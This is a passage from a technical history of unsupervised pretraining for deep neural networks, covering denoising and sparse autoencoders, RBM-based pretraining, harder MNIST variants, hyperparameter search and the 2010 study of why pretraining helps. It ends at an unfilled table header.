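The small network from the RBM example can also serve as a denoising autoencoder with tied weights. It has three pixels, two hidden units and biases fixed at zero. The first hidden unit has weights 1, 1 and −1, and the second has −1, 0 and 1. The clean image is x = (1, 1, 0). Masking noise sets randomly chosen pixels to 0, in this case the second, so the encoder receives x̃ = (1, 0, 0).

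The hidden units receive inputs of 1 and −1 and take the values 0.731 and 0.269. The decoder's three sums are then 0.462, 0.731 and −0.462, which gives the reconstruction z = (0.614, 0.675, 0.386). The second pixel is fairly dark in the reconstruction, although its input to the encoder was white, because the first pixel activated a hidden unit connected to both. The loss between z and the clean image is 1.370.

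Each tied weight affects the loss twice, once in the encoder and once in the decoder. Larochelle, in *Denoising autoencoder*, a set of course slides, gives the gradient for an autoencoder with tied weights. With the corrupted image as the encoder's input it becomes

∂L/∂w_ij = x̃_i δ_j + h_j (z_i − x_i), where δ_j = h_j (1 − h_j) Σ_k w_kj (z_k − x_k)

| Weight | Encoder part | Decoder part | Gradient | Weight after one step |
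|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_11 | −0.216 | −0.283 | −0.498 | 1.050 |
| w_12 | +0.152 | −0.104 | +0.048 | −1.005 |
| w_21 | 0 | −0.238 | −0.238 | 1.024 |
| w_22 | 0 | −0.087 | −0.087 | 0.009 |
| w_31 | 0 | +0.283 | +0.283 | −1.028 |
| w_32 | 0 | +0.104 | +0.104 | 0.990 |

The step, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers the loss on this corrupted image to 1.330 and raises the value for the missing pixel from 0.675 to 0.682. The next time this image comes up, the noise will probably remove a different pixel. To fill the gaps, the network has to learn over many such steps which pixels tend to be dark together.

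### Compressing digits to thirty numbers

Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, published in *Science*, trained a deep autoencoder with a bottleneck. Its encoder for MNIST had layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units and a code of 30 linear units, and the decoder mirrored the encoder, for a total of eight layers of weights. They first trained a stack of four RBMs, rather than small autoencoders, for 50 epochs each. They then unfolded the stack, using each RBM's weights once in the encoder and once in the decoder, and fine-tuned all the layers with backpropagation for 200 epochs to reduce the reconstruction error.

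They printed reconstructions of ten test digits, one from each class, and reported an average squared error per image of 13.87 for PCA with 30 components and 3.00 for the autoencoder. With 784 pixels per image, these figures correspond to a typical error per pixel of about 13% and 6% of the range from white to black. Logistic PCA scored 8.01. It also has 30 linear code units, but it connects them directly to the pixels and passes the output through the logistic function σ. More than half of the improvement over ordinary PCA therefore came from an output suited to nearly black-and-white images, and the rest from the deep layers.

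The clearest evidence that deep autoencoders needed pretraining came from artificial images of curves, each determined by six numbers. Starting from random weights, an autoencoder with five hidden layers between the image and a six-unit code produced the average training image for every input, even after prolonged training. With pretraining, it improved quickly. A shallower autoencoder, with one hidden layer before the code, could learn without pretraining but took much longer than with it. Hinton and Salakhutdinov also found that deep autoencoders outperformed shallow ones with the same number of parameters, but this advantage disappeared as the number of parameters grew.

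Changing the learning rate, momentum or weight decay during pretraining, or training the RBMs for longer, made no significant difference after fine-tuning. Hinton and Salakhutdinov concluded that pretraining only has to find a good region from which to start fine-tuning.

They also reported a test error of 1.2% on permutation-invariant MNIST for a classifier like the one in Hinton's tutorial slides, pretrained without labels and fine-tuned by backpropagation. The best published network trained from random weights, which had one hidden layer, had an error of 1.6%. The DBN paper of the same year listed 1.51% for a network trained only by backpropagation. The pretrained network's error was therefore 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower, but the networks differed in depth and size.

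### Pretraining with and without labels

In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007), Bengio and colleagues supplied the missing comparison between deep networks trained with RBM pretraining, with autoencoder pretraining and from random weights. They chose the layer sizes by validation error in each case. The deep networks had three to five hidden layers, usually with about 500 units each.

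Pretraining differs from ordinary training both in adding layers one at a time and in ignoring the labels. To separate these two differences, they also included a control that added layers one at a time but used the labels. They trained a network with one hidden layer to classify digits, threw away its output layer, and used the hidden layer's activities as input for the next such network. Once all the layers were in place, they fine-tuned this network like the others.

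In a second experiment, Bengio and colleagues limited the top hidden layer to 20 units. The table gives the figures from the slides of their December 2006 conference talk.

| Pretraining | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Training error, 20 top units (%) | Test error, 20 top units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBMs | 0 | 1.2 | 0.008 | 1.5 |
| Autoencoders | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| One layer at a time, with labels | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.9 |
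| None, deep network | 0.004 | 2.4 | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| None, one hidden layer | 0.004 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Adding layers one at a time with labels lowered the deep network's test error from 2.4% to 2.0%, which was no better than a single hidden layer. Training the layers without labels lowered it by another 0.6 points or more. Bengio and colleagues suggested that the supervised version is "too greedy". A first layer that has to separate the digits immediately may discard information that only later layers could use, whereas a layer that has to reconstruct its input must keep that information. *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier supervised methods, from 1990 and 1996, that build a network piece by piece. It reports that such methods did well on some exceptionally hard artificial problems but commonly overfitted on ordinary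 ones.

In the first results, all the deep networks fitted the training set almost perfectly. This was puzzling, since their training error should have been high if they failed because gradient descent got stuck. Bengio and colleagues suspected that a large top layer could fit the digits by itself, even on top of badly trained lower layers, so they limited it to 20 units. The training error of the deep network without pretraining then rose to 0.59%, which they took as support for the idea that pretraining helps optimisation. The test errors fit that idea less well, as the same network's test error fell slightly, from 2.4% to 2.2%, despite its higher training error. A larger study in 2010 returned to the question.

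Both networks without pretraining were weak by the standards of the time. The one with a single hidden layer misclassified 1.9% of the test digits, compared with 1.6% for the similar network that Simard and colleagues had trained three years earlier. Part of pretraining's advantage in this table may therefore come from weak baselines.

The gap between RBMs and autoencoders also depended on how much work went into each. In their August 2006 technical report, Bengio and colleagues gave an error rate of 1.4% for both. They noted that the DBN was slower to train, that they had run fewer experiments with it, and that more tuning might improve it. By December the DBN's error rate was 1.2%, while the autoencoder's was still 1.4%.

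Bengio and colleagues used autoencoders with no bottleneck, no enforced sparsity and no noise, which should have been able to copy their input. They believed that weight decay and stochastic gradient descent kept the weights too small for such copying. They found that hidden layers still worked well when they did not shrink from one level to the next.

### Sparse codes

At New York University, LeCun's group developed autoencoders with sparse codes and used them in convolutional networks. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, 2006) describes an autoencoder that passes every code unit through a steep S-shaped curve. The curve's threshold follows the unit's own recent average, so the unit becomes active only when its input is unusually high. Such units are saturated most of the time and pass almost no gradient back to the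 encoder, so ordinary backpropagation fails. The method instead finds, for each image, the code that gives a good reconstruction while staying close to the encoder's output, and then adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to suit that code.

Trained on whole MNIST digits with 196 code units, the method learned pen strokes and could rebuild most digits by adding a few of them together. For classification, Ranzato and colleagues trained it on patches of 5 by 5 pixels and used the resulting 50 filters as the first layer of a larger version of LeNet-5, whose other layers started from random weights. They kept the filters fixed for ten epochs and then trained all the layers together.

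| Training examples | Random first layer, test error (%) | Pretrained first layer, test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 60,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 60,000 and 550,000 elastic distortions | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Pretraining prevented about ten errors in each row. The consistency is encouraging, although all three rows use the same test digits. Enlarging the network helped more, lowering the error rate from LeNet-5's 0.95% to 0.70% without pretraining.

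The 0.39% error rate was the lowest reported on MNIST, by one test digit. Ranzato and colleagues wrote that it was not statistically different from the 0.40% of Simard and colleagues, who had used no pretraining. LeCun listed the two results together as 0.40% in his slides *Deep Learning* (May 2008). Hinton was less cautious, and in a tutorial slide headed *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data* he gave 0.39% as a "record" for layer-by-layer pretraining. The experiment had pretrained only one layer, with 1,300 of the network's parameters.

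A second paper from the group, *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* by Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun, argued that making the code sparse, and so limiting the information in it, has much the same effect as the partition function Z in an RBM. An RBM gives its training images low energy, and Z stops it from giving low energy to every other image as well. In an autoencoder the reconstruction error plays the role of the energy, and an autoencoder that just copies its input reconstructs every possible image equally well. If the number of available codes is limited, only some images can have a low reconstruction error, and training ensures that these include the digits.

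In "Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks" (2007), Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun trained a sparse autoencoder, an RBM and PCA on 20,000 MNIST digits, with 200 code units each, then trained the same linear classifier on each set of codes. With 1,000 labelled examples of each digit, the sparse autoencoder gave the best results at a moderate level of sparsity. With very few labels, the RBM was competitive. The method with the lowest reconstruction error did not have the lowest classification error, so good reconstruction was not a reliable sign of a useful code. When they stacked a second, very sparse autoencoder with ten units on the first, its units came to resemble the ten digits, although it was trained without labels. With some random starting weights, the units included two shapes of 9 and no 4.

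### Corrupted inputs

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) introduced the denoising method in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*. They reasoned that people recognise partly hidden objects, so a good code should be recoverable from part of the input. Noise is added to a layer's input only while that layer is learning. The trained layer then receives clean input and passes clean codes to the next layer, which learns to repair corrupted versions of them. Fine-tuning also uses clean images. Because copying a noisy input does not restore the clean one, the code can be larger than the input. On most of their tasks, a first layer of about 2,000 units for 784 pixels performed best on the validation set.

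Without noise, most first-layer hidden units trained on MNIST had weights that looked random. With a quarter or half of the pixels missing, many more responded to strokes or loops, and the patterns became larger as the noise increased. In 2010 Vincent and colleagues tested whether weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would have the same effect. They trained autoencoders on small patches of natural photographs with ten strengths of weight decay, and none learned edge detectors, whereas autoencoders trained with enough random noise did.

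The 2010 paper also reports results on standard MNIST, using 50,000 digits for training and 10,000 for validation. All the networks went through the same fine-tuning procedure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| SVM | 1.40 ± 0.23 |
| One hidden layer, RBM | 1.21 ± 0.21 |
| Three hidden layers, RBMs | 1.24 ± 0.22 |
| Three hidden layers, ordinary autoencoders | 1.40 ± 0.23 |
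| Three hidden layers, denoising autoencoders | 1.28 ± 0.22 |

The denoising network made 12 fewer errors than the one with ordinary autoencoders, a difference well within the intervals. It also had one more hyperparameter to tune, the noise level, which is zero in an ordinary autoencoder. A network with a single hidden layer had the lowest error rate, so these figures don't show that depth helps either. The better evidence for denoising came from eight harder tasks, five of them based on MNIST digits, where it beat ordinary autoencoders on all but one.

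Vincent and colleagues acknowledged that training a network to remove noise was an old idea. LeCun had done it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, as had Patrick Gallinari, LeCun and colleagues in a paper the same year. These earlier researchers used almost the same model to build memories that could recall a stored pattern from a damaged version. Vincent and colleagues were the first to use it to pretrain the layers of a classifier.

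### Why autoencoders came so close to RBMs

On standard MNIST, ordinary autoencoders trailed RBMs by 0.2 points or less in both Montreal comparisons, and denoising reduced the gap to four test digits. The DBN proof about stacking RBMs concerns the log-probability of the training images, which these autoencoders were not trained to model. They still gave most of the same benefit, so the proof cannot be the general reason why pretraining works. It could still partly explain why RBMs work, but their small advantage over autoencoders left little for it to explain.

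The two methods are also more alike than their theories suggest. Vincent and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's encoder computes the same function of the image as an RBM's hidden probabilities. When researchers stack RBMs to initialize a classifier, they normally pass these probabilities to the next layer instead of random binary states, so the finished networks have the same form. The training rules are related too, because the gradient of the reconstruction error approximates the gradient of an RBM's log-probability, much as contrastive divergence does.

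Unlike an autoencoder, an RBM is not trained to reproduce each image exactly. Hinton and Salakhutdinov explain that it can turn image A into image B without penalty, provided that other images turn into A often enough to keep the overall distribution the same. It can therefore have more hidden units than pixels without learning to copy. Its hidden units also switch on and off at random during training. Ranzato and colleagues thought this noise might limit the information in the code, as sparsity does, while Vincent and colleagues suggested it might make the code robust, as corrupted inputs do. If they were right, RBMs did well partly for a reason unrelated to modelling probabilities.

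### Earlier layer-wise methods

Unsupervised learning in layers and stacked autoencoders both predate 2006. Dana Ballard proposed hierarchies of autoencoders in 1987, and in 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a stack of recurrent networks, which read sequences one item at a time. Each network learned to predict the next item and passed only the items it had failed to predict to the network above. Schmidhuber has since argued, in published surveys and criticisms, that this was the first working form of unsupervised pretraining for deep networks and that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have received credit that belongs to earlier researchers. Hinton and Salakhutdinov did not cite Ballard or Schmidhuber, and neither did Bengio and colleagues in their August 2006 report. Larochelle and colleagues credited Hinton's 2006 paper with proposing unsupervised learning at each stage of a deep network. That paper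 contributed a new procedure based on RBMs, and a result on a public dataset that other groups could compare with their own. Schmidhuber has a strong claim to the general idea, but the experiments that persuaded other researchers to adopt it date from 2006 onwards.

### Data other than MNIST

All of these groups used other data as well, though often to measure something other than classification.

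| Work | Data besides standard MNIST | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Salakhutdinov | artificial curves, patches of faces | reconstruction error |
| Hinton and Salakhutdinov | 804,414 Reuters news stories, 20 Newsgroups postings | finding documents on the same topic |
| Bengio and colleagues | Abalone (shellfish measurements), cotton futures prices | prediction error, DBNs only |
| Ranzato and colleagues, both papers | patches of photographs from the Berkeley collection | appearance of the filters |
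| Vincent and colleagues, 2008 | altered MNIST digits, rectangles, convex shapes | classification error |
| Vincent and colleagues, 2010 | the same, music clips, patches of photographs | classification error, appearance of the filters |

The *Science* paper covered the widest range of data. Its autoencoder clearly beat latent semantic analysis, a standard retrieval method based on PCA, on news stories. On faces, its average squared error was only slightly lower than PCA's, at 126 compared with 135. The test faces came from ten people who were not in the training set.

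Evidence that pretraining improves prediction was much weaker outside MNIST. On Abalone, with 2,177 training examples, the best pretrained network had a squared error of 4.18, compared with 4.20 without pretraining. On cotton prices, with 3,135 examples and 13 inputs, unsupervised pretraining reduced the error rate from 43.0% to 35.8%, and also using the labels during pretraining reduced it to 31.4%. Those gains required an RBM designed for continuous inputs. With the standard RBM, unsupervised pretraining raised the error rate to 45.0%. On music clips from ten genres, the denoising network's error rate was 16.0% and the SVM's was 14.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between test splits.

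Bengio and colleagues had reason to expect such uneven results, because pretraining learns only how the inputs are distributed and so should help most when that distribution already separates the classes. In their 2006 talk, they described MNIST as such a case because its digits form "nice clusters". For other data, they recommended adding the labels to the pretraining, as they had done with cotton prices.

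## Harder versions of MNIST made in Montreal in 2007

At the start of 2007, MNIST was the only dataset on which researchers had compared the new deep networks with the best other classifiers. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues pointed this out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors of Variation* (2007). They noted that many methods do well on MNIST and that its classes are already well separated, so the advantage of deep networks might not carry over to harder problems. To test this, they made seven harder tasks, four of them from MNIST digits, and added a reference task with plain digits.

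Real images are hard to classify partly because many things vary without changing the correct label, such as lighting, viewing angle and background. Larochelle and colleagues called these "factors of variation". A training set cannot cover every combination of them, since ten kinds of lighting, 36 angles and 100 backgrounds already give 36,000 pictures of a single object. DeCoste and Schölkopf had dealt with such variation in their SVMs by choosing distortions in advance, which requires an expert to identify each one. The Montreal group wanted to know whether deep networks could learn from examples alone to ignore this variation.

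### The eight tasks

All the images measure 28 by 28 pixels, like those of MNIST.

| Task | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 10,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Rotated digits | 10,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Digits on random backgrounds | 10,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Digits on photographs | 10,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 10,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
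| Rectangle outlines | 1,000 | 200 | 50,000 |
| Rectangles made of photographs | 10,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Convex shapes | 6,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |

Larochelle and colleagues made the rotated digits by turning each one by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. For the random backgrounds, they set each background pixel independently to a random grey level between 0 and 255. For the photographic backgrounds, they used patches from 20 black-and-white pictures downloaded from the internet, leaving out patches with little texture. With so few pictures, a network can learn the backgrounds as well as the digits, which makes this task somewhat artificial.

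The other three tasks have two classes each. In two of them, the network has to determine whether a rectangle is taller than it is wide. The rectangle is either a white outline on black or a patch of one photograph on top of another. In the third, the network has to determine whether a white region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The group made convex regions by intersecting random half-planes, and non-convex ones by joining several convex regions and checking that the result was not convex. They balanced the average number of white pixels in the two classes so that a method could not succeed just by measuring area.

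The plain digits are not the standard MNIST split. In a later paper on the same tasks, Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain that the original training and test digits were shuffled together. The smaller training set made experiments faster and differences between methods easier to see. The large test set also gave more precise scores. For an error rate p measured on n test images, the usual 95% interval is

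p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

At an error rate of 3%, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.15 percentage points with 50,000 test images and ±0.33 with 10,000. This interval reflects only the random choice of test images, not variation from the training set, the random starting weights or the choice of hyperparameters.

### Results that still stand

Larochelle and colleagues compared DBNs and stacked autoencoders that had three hidden layers against SVMs and an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. They also included a DBN with one hidden layer. Unlike Hinton and colleagues, they fine-tuned their DBNs by backpropagation. The table gives test errors for the six tasks whose results never needed correction. The SVM in the table uses a Gaussian kernel, which compares images by the squared distance between their pixels.

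| Task | SVM (%) | Ordinary network, 1 hidden layer (%) | DBN, 1 hidden layer (%) | Autoencoders, 3 hidden layers (%) | DBN, 3 hidden layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 3.03 | 4.69 | 3.94 | 3.46 | 3.11 |
| Random backgrounds | 14.58 | 20.04 | 9.80 | 11.28 | 6.73 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 22.61 | 27.41 | 16.15 | 23.00 | 16.31 |
| Rectangle outlines | 2.15 | 7.16 | 4.71 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
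| Rectangles made of photographs | 24.04 | 33.20 | 23.69 | 24.05 | 22.50 |
| Convex shapes | 19.13 | 32.25 | 19.92 | 18.41 | 18.63 |

The SVM and the three-layer DBN tied on plain digits, but on digits with random backgrounds the DBN made 3,925 fewer errors on the 50,000 test images. This was much stronger evidence that a DBN could outperform an SVM than the well-known 2006 result, which was based on a difference of 15 digits. It also came from a task on which the SVM clearly performed poorly.

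The photographic backgrounds complicate the case for depth. The DBN did far better than the SVM there too, but it did just as well with one hidden layer as with three, and the three-layer autoencoder network was no better than the SVM. The DBN's advantage on this task therefore did not come from the number of layers. On the other five tasks in the table, the three-layer DBN beat the one-layer version by more than the confidence intervals. That is better evidence for depth than standard MNIST had provided, particularly as Larochelle and colleagues allowed the one-layer DBN a much larger hidden layer to compensate for having fewer layers.

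The benefit of pretraining is harder to isolate. The one-layer DBN has the same depth as the ordinary network and had lower error on every task. But the study tried ordinary networks with at most 700 hidden units, while the DBN could have thousands, so part of the difference may come from size. The study also didn't train a deep network from random weights, which would have shown what pretraining adds to a three-layer network.

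### The corrected rotation results

In the 2007 paper, the SVM had the lowest error on rotated digits, 10.38% compared with 12.30% for the three-layer DBN. Larochelle and colleagues suggested that 10,000 examples were enough to cover a single factor of variation, so an SVM could classify each test digit by comparing it with similar training digits.

That ranking later changed. In a footnote to their 2008 paper on denoising autoencoders, Vincent and colleagues reported that the group had regenerated both rotated datasets "to fix a problem in the initial data generation process". They did not explain the problem in the footnote. They took corrected scores for the earlier methods from the group's data page.

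| Method | Rotated digits, 2007 (%) | Rotated digits, corrected (%) | Rotated digits on photographs, 2007 (%) | Rotated digits on photographs, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 10.38 | 11.11 | 32.62 | 55.18 |
| DBN, 1 hidden layer | 12.11 | 14.69 | 31.84 | 52.21 |
| Autoencoders, 3 hidden layers | 11.43 | 10.30 | 24.09 | 51.93 |
| DBN, 3 hidden layers | 12.30 | 10.30 | 28.51 | 47.39 |

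On the corrected rotated digits, both deep networks beat the SVM by 0.8 percentage points, just outside the confidence intervals, while the SVM still beat the one-layer DBN by a wide margin. On rotated digits with photographs, the correction changed the best method from autoencoders to the DBN and raised every error rate by about 19 to 28 points. The original version was evidently far easier than its makers had intended.

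In the 2007 results, the autoencoder network had almost the same error on photographic backgrounds with rotation (24.09%) as without it (23.00%), although rotation should have made the task harder. Larochelle and colleagues called this surprising and suspected that the deep models were sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. The main cause was probably a fault in the dataset, since rotation raises the error to 51.93% with the corrected data.

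Anyone citing the study should therefore use the 2007 figures for the six other tasks and the corrected figures for the two rotated ones. Vincent and colleagues' table leaves out the ordinary network, whose 2007 errors of 17.62% and 42.17% on the rotated tasks come from the faulty data. Overall, the correction helps the case for deep networks. A three-layer network had the lowest error on four of the eight tasks in the 2007 figures and has the lowest on five after the correction, with ties or near ties on the other three.

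### Smoother backgrounds

The DBN's error was 6.73% on random backgrounds and 16.31% on photographs. Photographs differ from random noise in many ways, but Larochelle and colleagues suspected that the DBN did worse on them because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar grey levels. They tested this with artificial backgrounds in which they could vary only that similarity.

For each background they drew 784 numbers, one per pixel, from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance

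Σ = γK + (1 − γ)I

I is the identity matrix, which makes every pixel independent of the others. K makes nearby pixels more strongly correlated than distant ones, with a range of about six pixels. γ took six values, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (smooth patches of light and dark). A fixed curve then converted the numbers to grey levels so that, for every γ, each level from black to white was equally likely at each pixel, and changing γ changed only the correlation between pixels.

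A hidden unit that adds up 25 neighbouring pixels illustrates why correlation could matter so much. If background grey levels are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, each pixel has a variance of 1/12 and the sum averages 12.5. A pen stroke covering all 25 pixels raises the sum to 25. When the background pixels are independent, their fluctuations largely cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(25/12), or about 1.4, and the stroke stands out by almost nine standard deviations. When all 25 share one grey level, nothing cancels, so the standard deviation is 25/√12, or about 7.2, and the stroke stands out by less than two. The unit would then often respond to a bright patch of background as if it were ink.

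Larochelle and colleagues tested the SVM and the two deep networks, and all three did worse as the backgrounds became smoother. The deep networks' advantage over the SVM also shrank. The group found this worrying, because real images are more like smooth backgrounds than like pure noise.

They noted that harder backgrounds might call for larger networks, whereas they had kept the layer sizes fixed across the six datasets. But their DBN already had hidden layers of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,000 units, with more than 12 million weights in total, and they could not easily make it much larger.

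### Photographs of toys

Size became a more serious obstacle on NORB, a dataset of photographs made by LeCun's group. As LeCun (2006) describes in *Generic Object Detection and Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Illumination*, it shows 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Two cameras side by side photographed each toy from 18 directions and nine heights under six kinds of lighting, giving 972 pairs of images per toy. Five toys in each category are for training and the other five for testing, so a classifier has to recognise toys it has never seen. In the harder versions, according to the NYU page for the dataset, the toys also vary in size, position, rotation, brightness and contrast and appear on random backgrounds.

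Larochelle and colleagues worked with pairs of 108 by 108 pixel images, which give a network 23,328 inputs, compared with 784 for MNIST. A fully connected first layer of 3,000 units would need about 70 million weights. The deep models did not fit in memory, so the group reduced the images to 54 by 54 pixels and trained the largest networks they could.

| Method | Error on reduced NORB images (%) |
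|---|---|
| DBN, 3 hidden layers | 51.6 |
| Autoencoders, 3 hidden layers | 48.0 |
| SVM | 43.6 |
| Ordinary network, 1 hidden layer | 43.2 |

The order is almost the reverse of the one for digits on random backgrounds. The DBN came last, and the ordinary network, which had the highest error on all eight Montreal tasks in 2007, came first. The results show that in 2007 the fully connected networks that did so well on digits were not yet practical for larger images. They do not prove that pretraining fails on photographs, because the experiments were preliminary, the paper gives them only one sentence, and the memory limit restricted the deep networks most.

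The problem arose partly because the study chose to leave out built-in knowledge of images, as permutation-invariant MNIST does. LeCun's slides also describe a convolutional network for NORB whose first layer has 16 detectors of 5 by 5 pixels, or 400 weights plus biases. Such a network fit easily in memory.

In their 2009 paper on training strategies, Larochelle and colleagues cited the 2007 study as evidence that depth helps when a task is complex enough and there is enough data to capture that complexity. The digit tasks mostly support this. The 2007 paper was more guarded, adding that the advantage lasts only until the data become too complex and computing power becomes the limit.

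### How much tuning each method received

The group used the validation set to choose hyperparameters for every method, but searched for them in different ways. For the SVMs and the ordinary network, they used grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. They searched a coarse grid for the SVMs, then a finer one around the best point. Grid search was impractical for the deep models, which had many more hyperparameters and could take over a day to train. Even with only two values for each of 32 hyperparameters, a grid would need more than four billion runs.

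People therefore guided the search for the deep models. They fixed the layer sizes, looked for good learning rates, then considered changing the sizes and started again. According to the 2007 paper, this generally took 50 to 150 configurations per deep model. Bergstra and Bengio, who had both worked on the study, later gave lower counts for the three-layer DBN, with an average of 41 trials per task. It had 102 trials on photographic backgrounds but only 13 on random backgrounds, where a good result came quickly. The grids for the ordinary network averaged 100 trials.

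The ordinary network was tuned with more trials than the DBN, but the deep models had the advantage in other respects. An expert who looks at each result before choosing the next trial can learn more from 41 trials than a grid can from 100, and the group applied what they had learned on one dataset to the next. They also decided whether to enlarge a deep network partly by comparing its validation error with that of other models, such as the ordinary network. So they had a reason to keep working on a deep network that was behind, whereas the grid for the ordinary network stopped at 700 units regardless of how that network compared.

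The SVMs had a small advantage because the group retrained them on the training and validation sets together after choosing their hyperparameters. This gave them 12,000 examples on most tasks instead of 10,000. The group couldn't do the same for the deep networks because it used the validation set to decide when to stop training them. On plain digits, where the SVM and the DBN differed by 0.08 percentage points, the extra examples could easily have determined which did better.

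### Random search

Bergstra and Bengio returned to these tasks with random search, a simpler method that needs no expert judgement. It chooses every hyperparameter at random within a set range, trains the network, and repeats. Random search has an advantage over a grid because only a few hyperparameters usually matter. Suppose the learning rate matters and the weight decay doesn't. A grid of nine trials, with three values for each, tests only three learning rates, while nine random trials test nine. For the ordinary network, Bergstra and Bengio estimated that between one and four of the seven hyperparameters mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate was always among them, but the others changed from task to task, so a grid designed for one task would waste trials on another.

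The number of trials needed depends on how much of the search space gives good results. If good settings occupy a fraction f of the space, the chance of finding at least one of them in T trials is

1 − (1 − f)^T

On plain digits, the best settings for the ordinary network seemed to fill between an eighth and a quarter of the search space. If they fill a quarter, eight random trials will include at least one of them 90% of the time.

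Across the eight tasks, eight random trials matched or beat the 2007 grids of about 100 trials. Bergstra and Bengio then added the option of preprocessing the pixels, for example by normalising them. This made the search harder, but with 64 trials or more it gave better networks than before. The ordinary network in the 2007 study could therefore have been tuned better, and some of the DBN's lead over it came from that poor tuning. Bergstra and Bengio published these results as curves instead of a table of scores, so it is hard to say how much of the lead remained.

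Random search was less successful with DBNs, which had up to 32 hyperparameters. After 128 trials, the best DBN was better than the hand-tuned three-layer one on convex shapes, worse on all three tasks with backgrounds behind the digits, and equal on the other four. (The paper's abstract mentions seven datasets, but its text lists eight.) Deep networks had shown their largest advantage in 2007 on the tasks with backgrounds, so some of that advantage depended on expert tuning. Even large random searches gave quite variable results.

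None of this overturned the ranking of DBNs and SVMs. Bergstra and Bengio did not rerun the SVMs, but a companion paper by Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, gives figures for two of the tasks that are comparable with the earlier SVM scores. It allowed random search up to 200 trials. On rotated digits with photographs, the resulting DBN had an error of 50.52%, worse than the hand-tuned DBN's 47.39% but better than the SVM's 55.18%. On convex shapes, the paper's table gives 18.97%, about the same as the SVM's 19.13%, but its text gives 17%, so the result is uncertain even on the one task where random search seemed to beat the experts.

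### Automatic search

The companion paper's main contribution was a search method that used the results of earlier trials to choose new ones, as a person does. The most successful version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, started with 30 random trials. It then divided the results into the best 15% and the rest, and estimated how often each setting occurred in each group. To choose the next trial, it generated 100 candidates resembling the best group and picked the one most typical of that group relative to the other group. Each trial could run for up to an hour on a graphics processor.

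| Search method for the DBN | Convex shapes (%) | Rotated digits on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 82 and 27 trials | 18.63 | 47.39 |
| Random, up to 200 trials | 18.97 | 50.52 |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator, up to 200 trials | 14.13 | 44.55 |

On convex shapes, the automatic search lowered the DBN's error by 4.5 percentage points. The DBN and the SVM had differed by half a point in the 2007 table. The learning method was the same, but the search could also choose a pixel transformation that was not available in 2007 and use different contrastive divergence settings for each layer. These options may have contributed as much to the improvement as the search itself.

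In 2008 Vincent and colleagues had reported an error of 44.49% for denoising autoencoders on rotated digits on photographs, almost three points better than the hand-tuned DBN. The automatic search brought the DBN to within 0.06 points of that score. The apparent advantage of one pretraining method over the other was therefore no larger than the effect of a better search, although denoising autoencoders might also have improved if someone had tuned them the same way.

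Bergstra and colleagues concluded that how well a DBN does on convex shapes is "not a fully specified, empirically answerable question" unless one also states how the hyperparameters were chosen. They proposed treating the hyperparameter search as part of the learning method and budgeting computing time for it.

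## The 2010 study of why pretraining helped

Two training runs with identical hyperparameters give different scores because they start from different random weights. A number called the random seed determines these weights, and most early papers on pretraining had tried only one seed or a handful. In 2007 Bengio and colleagues noticed that deep networks without pretraining gave extremely variable results when the top layer was small, but published a single score for each method.

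Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, repeated the comparison with up to 400 seeds per setting to explain why pretraining worked, not to improve on earlier scores. Erhan, Manzagol and colleagues (2009) had reported a first round of these experiments in *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training*. Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) described some of the later ones in a short conference paper with the same title as the main study.

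### Three possible explanations

Fine-tuning minimises the same loss in the same way with or without pretraining, so any benefit has to come from the starting weights. Erhan and colleagues considered three ways pretrained weights might be better.

The simplest possible explanation is the size of the pretrained weights. Ordinary training starts from small weights, which the study drew at random from between −1/√k and 1/√k for a unit with k incoming connections. For a unit connected to 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.036. Pretraining makes the weights larger, and gradient descent might work better simply because it starts from larger weights.

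Pretraining might also help optimisation. Gradient descent leads to whichever minimum lies downhill from the starting point, and from a pretrained start it might reach a lower one. Bengio and colleagues had favoured this explanation in 2007, writing in their abstract that pretraining "mostly helps the optimization".

The remaining possibility is regularisation, which means restricting a network so that it does better on new examples, often while fitting the training set less closely. Weight decay is a familiar example. Pretrained hidden layers capture the main ways in which the images vary. If the same features help to tell digits apart, fine-tuning could end in a minimum where the network classifies new digits more accurately, even if the training loss is no lower.

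| Explanation | Expected training error with pretraining | Expected test error with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
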